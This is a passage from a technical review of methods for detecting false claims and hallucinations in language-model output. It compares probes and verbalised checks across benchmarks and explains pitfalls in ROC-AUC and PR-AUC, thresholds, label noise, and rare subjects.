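Separate entities keep a probe from relying on remembered names, and separate templates keep it from relying on which answers are usually true. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that models can guess the answers to some kinds of question. They infer nationality from a person's name, and often give the most common answer when there are few possibilities, such as "red" for the colour of something. Similarly, if most training claims of the form "X plays football" are true and most of the form "X plays table tennis" are false, a probe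 could learn to associate truth with the word "football" and still do well on new athletes. This shortcut no longer works with a new template, such as one about composers.

The UHead detector is an exception. Vazhentsev and colleagues used a version that its makers had already trained on long texts about well-known subjects. They could test it only on Llama 3.1 8B, the one model in the comparison with a released version. The UHead dataset is close to this detector's training data, and AC-PopQA is not. On AC-PopQA, UHead's ROC-AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.89 for INTRA. On the UHead dataset, its PR-AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.37 for INTRA. Most of this reversal probably comes from the training data, so it is weak evidence about which design is better.

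Using one training set also makes the other probes' failures hard to interpret. Their training claims each state a single fact, and all come from one model's short answers. When a probe fails on other data, the suite can't show whether the method is at fault or would have worked with more varied training.

### Average results on three models

The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the nine datasets. Each column uses a different model to supply the probabilities, hidden states or verdicts for the same claims.

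| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised check with search | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 |
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 |
| Attention-pooling probe | 0.750 | 0.716 | 0.694 |
| Verbalised check | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 0.714 | 0.587 | 0.733 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.731 |
| MIND | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.700 |
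| SAPLMA | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.654 |

GPT-4.1, included as a reference point, averaged 0.840 without search. Among methods that use the three smaller models without search, INTRA had the highest average, at 0.733. It matched the verbalised check with search on Llama but scored 0.05 lower on Ministral and 0.07 lower on Phi.

These averages include AC-PopQA, which favours methods trained on it. On the eight out-of-domain datasets alone, INTRA averages 0.762 on Llama, 0.711 on Ministral and 0.676 on Phi. The plain verbalised check, which is untrained, averages 0.749, 0.730 and 0.700. INTRA therefore does better on Llama but worse on Ministral and Phi. It is still about four times faster, but the results don't show that it generalises better.

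The average also hides large differences between datasets. INTRA averages 0.777 on Llama, but it scores 0.89 on AC-PopQA, averages 0.90 on the three template datasets and averages only 0.68 on the other five. The same detector would have had a much lower average on a suite with fewer template datasets.

The GPT-4.1 row in the paper's Ministral ROC-AUC table mistakenly repeats the PR-AUC values. It gives 0.491 on AC-WH, which is about chance, whereas the Llama and Phi tables give 0.818. The row's average is 0.783 instead of 0.840, which makes GPT-4.1 look no better than Ministral with search. The tables also have smaller inconsistencies. For example, the difference-of-means probe's nine scores on Llama average 0.703, but the paper reports 0.714. Differences of about 0.01 between methods therefore deserve little weight.

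### Rankings that change with the model

On Phi-4-mini, two older methods, the difference-of-means probe and contrast-consistent search, beat INTRA by nearly 0.04. They also lead on the eight out-of-domain datasets, each averaging about 0.72. On Ministral, however, they are the worst of the trained methods.

This pattern contradicts one of the paper's conclusions. Vazhentsev and colleagues write that the difference-of-means probe does poorly on every dataset except Cities, the dataset it was introduced with, and take this as a sign of overfitting to a well-known benchmark. The probe does score 0.999 on Cities with Llama, but with the same model it also scores 0.82 on CounterFact, higher than INTRA's 0.79. With Phi it scores 0.86 on Companies and 0.79 on Common Claims, compared with INTRA's 0.76 and 0.66. With Ministral it scores only 0.58 on Cities. The probe's success depends on the language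 model at least as much as on the dataset.

Li and colleagues found similar reversals in their comparison of sixteen detectors. One was PRISM, a probe that uses a prompt to bring out signs of truth in the hidden states. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM scored 0.82 and SAPLMA 0.81. With Qwen3 8B, SAPLMA stayed at 0.81 while PRISM fell to 0.74, below the 0.77 from asking the model whether its answer was true. The researchers trained the probes on part of each dataset, so poor transfer between datasets can't explain the fall. They also had each language model write its own answers, so the test claims changed along with the model. Rankings also change in the suite by Vazhentsev and colleagues, where the claims stay fixed.

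INTRA's main advantage is that its performance never drops sharply. Its average varies by 0.08 across the three models, compared with 0.15 for the difference-of-means probe and 0.20 for contrast-consistent search. This consistency is useful to someone choosing a method before knowing which model it will be used on. If the model is already chosen, it makes more sense to compare the methods on that model.

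### Several shifts at once

Vazhentsev and colleagues list each dataset in their results under a heading, such as "multilingual" for X-Fact or "long-form" for AC-WH. But most of the datasets differ from the training data in several ways. X-Fact's claims are multilingual, written by people, and often about politics. AC-WH has long answers and many obscure subjects. UHead has long answers, a different author, and labels from a different model. Common Claims appears under "rule-generated", although GPT-3 wrote it.

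A low score on one of these datasets therefore has several possible causes. With Llama, INTRA scores 0.74 on AC-WH and 0.66 on UHead. Both sets of claims come from long answers, and UHead has the more famous subjects, so rarity can't be the reason for its lower score. The reason could be the different author, the labels, or the filter that removed over half of the claims.

Llama 3.1 8B generated the claims in both AC datasets, so a probe on Ministral or Phi trains on another model's claims, unlike a probe on Llama. INTRA's lower averages on Ministral and Phi may reflect this difference as well as the models' own knowledge.

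Gupta and Srikumar show how easily such a bundle could mislead. They trained a multilingual classifier to assign one of seven labels, from true to false plus two for unclear cases, using only the text of the claim. They then tested it on three sets, and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the most common label. The scores are F1 averaged over the labels:

| Test set | Classifier | Baseline |
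|---|---|---|
| Same websites and languages as in training | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| New websites, same languages | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| New languages | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Changing the websites while keeping the languages lowered the score as much as in the last row, where the languages were new. Claims in a new language also tend to come from new websites, so most of the drop in the last row may not be due to language. When the researchers gave the classifier search results and details such as the website's name, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.42 on familiar websites but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 on new ones. The classifier had apparently learned patterns specific to each website.

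### Changing one factor at a time

A matched design changes one property of the claims and keeps the others as similar as possible. The eight topic tests by Shelmanov and colleagues come close to this design. For each topic, such as films or landmarks, Mistral 7B answers 100 questions about famous examples, and GPT-4o splits and labels the answers. The model, the form of the questions and the source of the labels stay the same across topics.

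Their UHead detector, trained only on biographies, had a PR-AUC of 0.66 on new biographies, 0.47 on films and 0.34 on landmarks. Part of this drop comes from lower base rates rather than poor transfer between topics. Mistral made fewer errors on films and landmarks, so a guessing detector would get only 0.10 and 0.12 on them, compared with 0.29 on biographies. A version trained on biographies and every other topic except the one under test scored at most 0.02 higher, so a lack of variety in the training topics was not the main problem. The nine-dataset suite couldn't have separated these explanations, because its datasets differ in much more than topic.

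Translation allows a similar test for language. In *XFEVER*, Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023) translated claims and evidence from FEVER, an English fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, into six languages. Because each fact appears in every language, a difference in scores between languages must come from the language or the translation. The test set includes both professional and machine translations to help tell these apart. However, the claims still cover subjects chosen from English Wikipedia, so a detector could do well in all six languages and still fail on local subjects, such as a Brazilian budget dispute.

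PopQA can test the effect of rarity with little else varying, because questions from one template, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?", differ mainly in how well known the film is. This works better for some relations than for others. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that models' accuracy rises with a subject's popularity for questions about directors, but hardly at all for questions about countries, where the subject's name often reveals the answer. Comparing detectors on popular and obscure subjects is therefore more informative within a single relation than across the whole dataset.

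A grid is a compromise between a bundled suite and a matched pair. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) arranges four datasets by the type of evidence they need and the origin of their claims:

| Evidence | Expert or curated claims | Real-world or social claims |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | SciFact | ClimateCheck |
| Web or Wikipedia | AVeriTeC | ClimateFEVER |

If a system does worse on both datasets in the right-hand column, the origin of the claims is a plausible cause. This evidence is only suggestive, because each cell holds a single dataset with its own subject and size. SciFact has biomedical claims and about 5,000 abstracts to search, while ClimateCheck has climate claims from social media and 394,000 abstracts. A retrieval-based check could do worse on ClimateCheck because the claims are worded informally, or because there are almost eighty times as many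 abstracts to search.

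## Scoring a detector without being misled

A detector can earn a high score without distinguishing true from false claims about the same topic. Suppose a test set contains 100 claims about little-known athletes, 90 of them false, and 100 claims about capital cities, 20 of them false. The detector gives every athlete claim a score of 0.9 and every city claim a score of 0.1. The ROC-AUC within each group is 0.5, because all the scores are tied and a tied pair counts as half correct.

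Pooling the groups gives 110 false claims and 90 true ones, which make 9,900 pairs:

| False claim about | True claim about | Pairs | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| an athlete | a city | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| an athlete | an athlete | 900 | 450 |
| a city | a city | 1,600 | 800 |
| a city | an athlete | 200 | 0 |

The detector gets 8,450 of the 9,900 pairs right, a ROC-AUC of 0.85. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses such a pooled score as a weighted average, where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same group:

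pooled = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between

Here both items come from the same group in about a quarter of the pairs, and the detector ranks 97% of the other pairs correctly, so the sum is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.85.

A group can be as small as one question. Many tests include only one answer to each question, which makes λ zero. A detector could then score highly just by recognising hard questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) lists features of questions that a detector could use this way, such as whether a question is multiple-choice.

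Recognising the group has some value, because a fact-checker with limited time should start with the claims about athletes. But a one-line rule could set the same priority, and neither the rule nor the detector would help find the 20 false claims about cities.

### The task-type shortcut in RAGTruth

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a real example of this in RAGTruth. The dataset has three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. In Llama 2 7B's test responses, about 82% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

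The researchers wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 54% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 12% of the others, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.712. The leading method, ReDeEP, scored 0.733. ReDeEP measures how much the model's attention heads copy from the supplied text and how much its later processing adds from its own knowledge. The table gives ROC-AUC for the rule, ReDeEP and two trained probes:

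| Detector | All tasks | Answers | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-type rule | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Every detector scores higher on the whole dataset than on any single task within it. On business descriptions, ReDeEP is worse than guessing. Similarly, on responses by Llama 2 13B, ReDeEP scores 0.82 overall but between 0.53 and 0.67 within tasks. The linear probe finds some errors within each task, but much less reliably than you would expect from its overall score.

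These figures don't prove that the detectors recognise the task, but the information they would need to do so is easy to find in the model. The prompts for business descriptions contain data in JSON, a format with brackets and field names, and a probe on the model's last layer identified these prompts perfectly. The problem arose when later papers combined the tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame the dataset, whose makers reported results separately for each task.

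### Groups among the errors

A single score can hide differences between kinds of error. Tan and colleagues found that sampling-based methods are much better at detecting errors that vary from one sample to the next than errors that recur. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked language models each question three times and scored the two kinds of error separately.

The researchers measured how well disagreement among the three answers distinguishes errors from correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, the ROC-AUC was 0.91 for errors that vary and 0.55 for errors that recur. About 65% of the errors recur, so the score for all errors would be 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.91, or about 0.68. That combined score makes the detector look mediocre, although it is very good at detecting errors that vary and almost useless for the more common errors that recur.

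Part of this gap is built in, because agreement among the answers both defines the groups and produces the score. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups but used the overlap in wording between the full responses as the score instead. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

### When pooling hides a good detector

Pooling can also lower a score. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated pooling two sets of scans when a model gives higher scores to everything in one of them. The pooled AUC was too high if that set also had more cancers and too low if it had fewer.

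*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs an extreme case. The detector ranks every item correctly within its group, but scores every item in each group above every item in the group before it. If half the items in each group are errors, the pooled ROC-AUC is 0.75 for two equal groups and 0.55 for ten.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of six detection methods, shows a milder version of this. One retrieval-based check scored 0.61 and 0.62 on two of the three datasets but 0.45 on all three together. The third dataset supplied about three quarters of all the correct answers, and the check probably gave many of these higher scores than it gave wrong answers from the other two.

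Even a method that beats another in every group can lose to it overall. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 answers that Stable LM 2 12B gave across four kinds of task. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method beat the other on all four tasks but lost to it on some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared when they adjusted each method's scores so that they had the same distribution in every task, roughly by replacing each score with its rank within the task.

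This adjustment discards any real information about which tasks are riskier, and it requires knowing which task each answer belongs to. If reviewers handle each kind of claim separately, the scores within groups are the relevant ones. If all claims go into one queue, the pooled score is relevant too, provided the test has roughly the same mixture of claims as the queue.

### Why PR-AUC is hard to average

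A detector that guesses at random has a ROC-AUC of about 0.5 on any dataset, but its PR-AUC depends on the share of claims that are false, so comparing PR-AUCs across datasets can be misleading. In the nine-dataset suite by Vazhentsev and colleagues, Attention Score has a PR-AUC of 0.751 on AC-PopQA with Llama 3.1 8B because about three quarters of the claims are false. Its ROC-AUC there is 0.497, which is no better than guessing. On AC-WH, INTRA has a PR-AUC of only 0.418, but its ROC-AUC of 0.735 is well above guessing.

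False claims are much rarer in AC-WH than in AC-PopQA. Methods that barely beat guessing on AC-WH have PR-AUCs of around 0.2, so the base rate is probably a little below that. A perfect detector would beat guessing by about 0.8 on AC-WH but by only 0.25 on AC-PopQA. An average across the two datasets leaves more room for detectors to differ on AC-WH, whether or not that dataset matters more.

It helps to express the gain over guessing as a share of the largest possible gain:

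(PR-AUC − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

INTRA's PR-AUC on AC-PopQA is 0.962, so its share of the possible improvement over guessing is (0.962 − 0.75) / 0.25, or 0.85. On AC-WH, its share is about 0.3 if the base rate is 0.18. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1 on both datasets, but scores in between still depend on the base rate.

PR-AUC also depends on how researchers calculate it, particularly for detectors that answer only yes or no. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that language models wrote from supplied documents and that people checked for faithfulness. The paper reports a PR-AUC of 0.742 for a verbalised check, called the judge, and 0.617 for SelfCheckGPT.

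The judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, with a precision of 0.601 at a recall of 0.821. The reported 0.742 matches the area under two straight lines. The first runs from an imaginary point with perfect precision and zero recall to the judge's actual point, and the second from there to full recall, where precision equals the base rate of 35%. Averaging precision over the hallucinated answers instead gives the judge about 0.56, which puts it behind SelfCheckGPT.

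### Thresholds that do not carry over

To act on a score, a user needs a threshold above which to flag a claim. Cherif tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another. Four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. They were wrong on 93% of the questions from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), 74% from Natural Questions (Google searches) and 2.5% from ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science).

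Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on each dataset and applied it to all three. The table gives the average F1 over six detection methods. The last row, calculated from the error rates, shows what flagging every answer would achieve:

| Source of the threshold | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
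| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag everything) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Flagging every answer in Natural Questions and TruthfulQA would work better than using each dataset's threshold on the other, although those thresholds appear to transfer well. When most answers are wrong, the threshold with the best F1 tends to be so low that it flags nearly every answer. The same threshold works very badly on ARC-Challenge, where nearly every answer is correct.

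Even if a detector worked equally well on every dataset, its precision at a fixed threshold would depend on the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. TruthfulQA has 186 wrong answers and 14 correct ones, so the detector would flag about 149 wrong answers and 3 correct ones, a precision of 98%. ARC-Challenge has 5 wrong answers and 195 correct ones, so it would flag 4 wrong answers and 39 correct ones, a precision of 9%. In practice, the detector's scores also shift between datasets, which changes the 80% and the 20%.

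ROC-AUC is also unreliable on ARC-Challenge because errors are so rare. All five wrong answers came from one model, so ROC-AUC could not be calculated for the other three. This left 18 of the study's 72 combinations of method, model and dataset without a score. Measuring agreement among samples scored 0.93 on ARC-Challenge, which affects the overall ranking. Averaged over the combinations, this method scores higher than asking the model to rate its own answer (0.69 versus 0.63), but the order reverses when the answers are pooled (0.64 versus 0.69).

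### Errors in the test labels

Wrong labels can raise or lower a detector's score, depending on which labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues collected up to six human judgements for each item in TRIVIA+, then measured how scores changed with four less reliable sets of test labels. A language model produced one set, which agreed with the human labels 74.9% of the time. For the other three, they changed about 15% of the labels, using minority opinions from selected annotators in one set, minority opinions from any annotator in another, and random flips in the third.

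The table gives the F1 of four detectors, including the judge with three worked examples added to its prompt and Mistral 7B fine-tuned on human labels.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge | Judge with examples | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Language model | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Selected annotators' minority opinions | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
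| Any annotator's minority opinions | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.620 |

Every score is higher with the language model's labels than with human labels, but by very different amounts. The score for the judge with examples rises from 0.69 to 0.93, because its prompt is almost the same as the one that produced the labels, and the two make many of the same mistakes. The judge without examples has no score, presumably because the labels are its own verdicts. The gap between the judge with examples and the fine-tuned Mistral grows from 0.03 with human labels to 0.22 with the language model's.

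In the nine-dataset suite, AC-WH poses a milder form of this risk for detectors that run on Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model from the same family labelled the dataset, but it had access to web pages.

Random flips have the opposite effect because they change many easy labels that the detectors had right, so correct verdicts count as mistakes. If 35% of answers are hallucinated and 15% of all labels flip at random, about 25% of the "hallucinated" labels and 9% of the "faithful" labels are wrong. This shrinks the distance between a detector's ROC-AUC and 0.5 by a third. A detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.80 would appear to score 0.70, and a perfect detector would score only 0.83.

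Replacing labels with minority opinions from selected annotators hardly changed F1. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mainly about hard cases, where detectors are often wrong too, so the changed labels raise a detector's score about as often as they lower it. This explanation fits less well when the minority opinions come from any annotator, because F1 then fell by 0.03 to 0.06.

Noise in the training labels had a smaller effect. Fine-tuning Mistral on any of the four noisy sets lowered its F1 on clean test labels from 0.66 to 0.63–0.64.

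### A reporting procedure

These problems suggest six steps for anyone reporting a detector's results.

1. Make all choices on separate data. This includes the groups, the threshold, the layer a probe uses and whether a high score means true or false. Chen and colleagues chose thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on the test set, and acknowledge that this may make their F1 scores too high. Cherif reversed the scores of three methods after finding that they ranked correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. A user without labelled data would not have known to do this.

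2. Report each group, with its size and base rate, and name the worst one. The lowest of many scores is partly a matter of chance, so a group with few errors needs a warning. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for answers of different lengths. Its detector scored at least 0.955 in each quarter of the data, but 0.865 ± 0.080 on the longest tenth, compared with 0.803 ± 0.106 for a rival. That group had only 31 answers, and the paper treats the comparison as undecided.

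3. Include trivial baselines. These should cover a rule that knows only the group, a rule that flags everything and a score based on length alone. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors, because hallucinated responses tend to be longer. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of AI descriptions of chest X-rays, length alone gave an AUC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and two other features raised it only to 0.858. Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend comparing any complex method with a simple linear probe.

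4. Give bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap draws a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After perhaps 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. To compare two detectors, score both on each draw and take the difference. Claims from the same answer should stay together, because their errors are related. A bootstrap cannot make up for missing variety, however. Cherif's interval for the score of 0.93 on ARC-Challenge runs from 0.88 to 0.98, but every draw reuses the same five wrong answers from one model, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

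5. Correct for multiple tests. If two detectors are equally good, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level will produce one false finding on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. It accepts the largest p-value that falls within its limit, along with all smaller ones. For p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Three results pass, whereas four would have passed without the correction. Vazhentsev and colleagues used this procedure when comparing detectors on subjects of different popularity. For languages, they picked the best of five methods in each language and tested it against the average of the others at a looser level of 10%. Picking the winner first makes a significant result more likely even if all five methods are equally good.

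6. Fix a false-positive rate and report recall. For example, set the threshold in each group so that the detector flags 5% of true claims, and state what share of false claims it catches. Unlike precision or F1, this figure doesn't depend on the base rate, and users can work out the consequences for their own data. If recall is 40%, then among 1,000 claims of which 2.5% are false, the detector will catch 10 false claims and raise about 49 false alarms. If 74% are false, it will catch 296 and raise 13 false alarms. Setting the threshold requires enough true claims in each group. TruthfulQA had only 14 correct answers in Cherif's test, so a single false alarm there would already be a rate of 7%.

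## Claims about rare and little-known subjects

Most developers of language models keep their training data private, so researchers can't count how often a subject appears in it. They instead estimate rarity from other statistics, which are least reliable for the rarest subjects.

### How researchers measure rarity

PopQA relies on Wikipedia page views. In WildHallucinations, which supplies the subjects of AC-WH, the sign of rarity is having no Wikipedia page.

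*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines seven statistics, including page views, Wikipedia article length and number of references, into a popularity score. It also adjusts the score for each type of subject, such as people or paintings, according to how well language models answered questions about that type. Types on which models do badly therefore count as less popular, so the score itself creates part of the link between popularity and accuracy. *ShadowBench* (2026) ranks subjects only within their own domain, so a subject near the bottom of a famous domain may be better known than one near the top of an obscure domain.

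Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with mentions in training data. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in all 7.4 trillion tokens of training text for the OLMo family of models, which its developers publish. Half were the most-mentioned subjects of each type in a random sample, and half were the least-mentioned. The rank correlation between page views and mentions was 0.755, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, but it fell to 0.408 among the most-mentioned subjects and 0.101 among the least-mentioned.

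Some of this difference is statistical, because correlations tend to be lower among subjects that differ less. But page views evidently distinguish famous subjects from obscure ones much better than they distinguish obscure subjects from each other.

Other comparisons give very different results. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the popularity of 525 concepts and their mentions in a public training collection. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds a correlation of only 0.35 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.26 between the number of times a subject appears in Wikidata and its mentions in training data.

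Counting mentions is also error-prone. The count for the 525 concepts includes only 49 mentions of "Dark Souls (video game)". Few writers would include the words in brackets, so the search probably missed most mentions of this well-known game.

Even a perfect count of a subject's mentions wouldn't show how often a particular fact about it appeared in a model's training data, since even a famous basketball player's birthplace may rarely be mentioned. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. Accuracy depended most on how many Wikipedia articles mentioned both the subject and the correct answer, and less on the popularity of either one.

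### More errors do not mean worse detection

Models make more errors on rare subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences and divided the subjects into three groups by page views. The model was right 52% of the time in the most popular group and 5% in the least popular. A detector could still do as well on rare subjects as on popular ones if it ranked the few correct answers above all the wrong ones.

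The difference in error rates can raise a detector's pooled score. Cheang and colleagues used page views alone to separate correct answers from the model's most common kind of error and got a ROC-AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.86 for token probability. Page views can't separate a true claim from a false one about the same person, so only scores within popularity groups show whether a detector does more than track popularity.

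Few published tests report such scores. One is by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, who trained a probe on Qwen3 14B to score short stretches of text that each state one fact. These are its results on biographies:

| Monthly page views of the person | Biographies | Stretches of text | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 52 | 1,386 | 0.953 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 84 | 2,150 | 0.951 |
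| Under 10,000 | 64 | 1,416 | 0.937 |

The share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 4.7% for the best-known people to 6.3% for the least-known. This increase is small compared with the change in the model's own reliability. The average uncertainty of its statements in the training data was 0.16 for the best-known people and 0.48 for the least-known.

However, Zhang and colleagues defined a statement's uncertainty by how much the model's samples disagree about it, without checking the facts. If 6 of 20 further samples contradict a statement, 9 support it and 5 don't mention it, its uncertainty is 6/15, or 0.4. An error the model repeats in every sample gets an uncertainty of 0, so a probe that gives it a low score counts as correct. When people checked 2,000 statements from all the kinds of text in the study, 8.6% of those with low uncertainty were false. Zhang and colleagues don't break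 this figure down by popularity, so the probe could be missing more false statements about obscure people than the table indicates.

The least-known group also includes people with thousands of page views a month. The PopQA results in the nine-dataset suite include much rarer subjects.

### Results by popularity in PopQA

Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the AC-PopQA test claims into five groups by popularity and calculated ROC-AUC within each. Subjects in the rarest group have at most 100 page views a month. Sequence probability and perplexity failed on this group, and sequence probability improved as popularity rose. The verbalised check was strongest relative to other methods on the rarest group, but its advantage shrank for better-known subjects. INTRA had the highest ROC-AUC in all five groups, with a statistically significant lead in each.

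Sequence probability probably fails because its score includes the probability of the subject's name. Suppose a model gives one obscure athlete's name a probability of 0.0001 and the correct sport 0.5, and gives another athlete's name 0.001 and an incorrect sport 0.1. The true claim then scores 0.00005 and the false one 0.0001, so the method ranks the false claim as more likely to be true.

If both athletes were famous, the model might give the correct sport a probability of 0.95 and the incorrect one 0.001. This difference would outweigh the difference in probability between the names. A verbalised check avoids the problem because its score doesn't include the probability of the name.

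INTRA's lead is evidence about rare subjects only within familiar data, because its training claims also came from PopQA.

Scoring within groups rules out the simplest shortcut, flagging every obscure subject. But among rare subjects, page views are a poor guide to how often a subject appears in the training data, so even the rarest group may contain some names that appeared often and others that hardly appeared. INTRA could still gain an advantage there by detecting which names are familiar to the model.

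### Results on AC-WH

AC-WH tests detectors on claims unlike INTRA's training data, although only about half of its subjects are rare by the Wikipedia measure. The table compares ROC-AUC on the two datasets for Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini:

| Method | AC-PopQA: Llama | Ministral | Phi | AC-WH: Llama | Ministral | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.715 | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.674 |
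| Perplexity | 0.733 | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Verbalised check | 0.728 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.738 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Verbalised check with search | 0.728 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.710 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| INTRA | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.693 | 0.699 |

On AC-PopQA, INTRA beats sequence probability by at least 0.11 on every model. On AC-WH, its lead shrinks to 0.035 on Llama and 0.025 on Phi, and on Ministral it scores 0.029 lower. Rarity may not be the cause of this drop, because AC-WH also differs from AC-PopQA in length and labelling.

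GPT-4.1 scored 0.818 on AC-WH without search. The best method running on one of the smaller models, UHead on Llama, scored 0.742. A better detector can therefore find many of the errors that INTRA misses, but it may need a model with more factual knowledge. Vazhentsev and colleagues don't give separate scores for the AC-WH subjects that have no Wikipedia page, which would test the effect of rarity more directly.

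### Whether search helps

Search should help most when the model hasn't learned a fact but someone has published it. This probably describes many PopQA claims, because even the obscure subjects have Wikipedia pages. Adding search results to the verbalised check raised its ROC-AUC by 0.12 on Ministral and 0.15 on Phi, but made no difference on Llama. Llama had the best score without search, so it had less room to improve. But this can't fully explain the result, because with search Llama scored lower than both other models.

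The identical Llama scores could look like a copying error, but the PR-AUCs differ slightly, at 0.854 without search and 0.860 with it.

On AC-WH, search lowered the score by 0.03 for Llama and raised it by 0.06 for Ministral and 0.01 for Phi. These effects are small, even though the dataset's labels come from web pages, which should give an advantage to a check that can read the web. The five search snippets per claim may have left out the relevant detail.

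On both datasets, GPT-4.1 without search beat all three smaller models with search. In these tests, a larger model's knowledge helped more than a few search snippets. Vazhentsev and colleagues report the effect of search only for whole datasets, so the published results don't show whether it helps more with the rarest subjects.

### Confident errors from common associations

A model that knows nothing about a person may still give a confident answer if the name suggests one. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such associations artificially. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on texts about half of them. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random.

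Suppose there are 100 possible cities. If ρ is 0, a surname gives no information about the city, so a model can give each city a probability of only about 1% for a person it has never seen. If ρ is 0.9, the model can learn to name the surname's usual city with about 90% confidence. It will be wrong about one unseen person in ten, and as confident about that person as about the other nine.

As ρ rose, perplexity, two measures of entropy, an attention score and a linear probe all became much worse at detecting hallucinations. The same happened when Wang and colleagues trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters on the invented people. A model that only memorised its training data would avoid these confident guesses, but it also could not generalise.

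The researchers then tested real models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured the association between a question's subject and the model's answer by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one. If 20 articles mention both and 120 mention at least one, the association is 0.17. On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector did worse as the association rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest association.

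Strong associations can occur with obscure subjects too. A forgotten film and its little-known star might appear in the same three articles, which gives the maximum overlap of 1. A model could then confidently name the star as the director. Darshan and colleagues report another likely example from PopQA. They asked a model three times what sport Masahito Noto plays, and it answered "baseball" each time, but the recorded answer is football. Baseball is very popular in Japan, so the Japanese name may have led the model to that answer.

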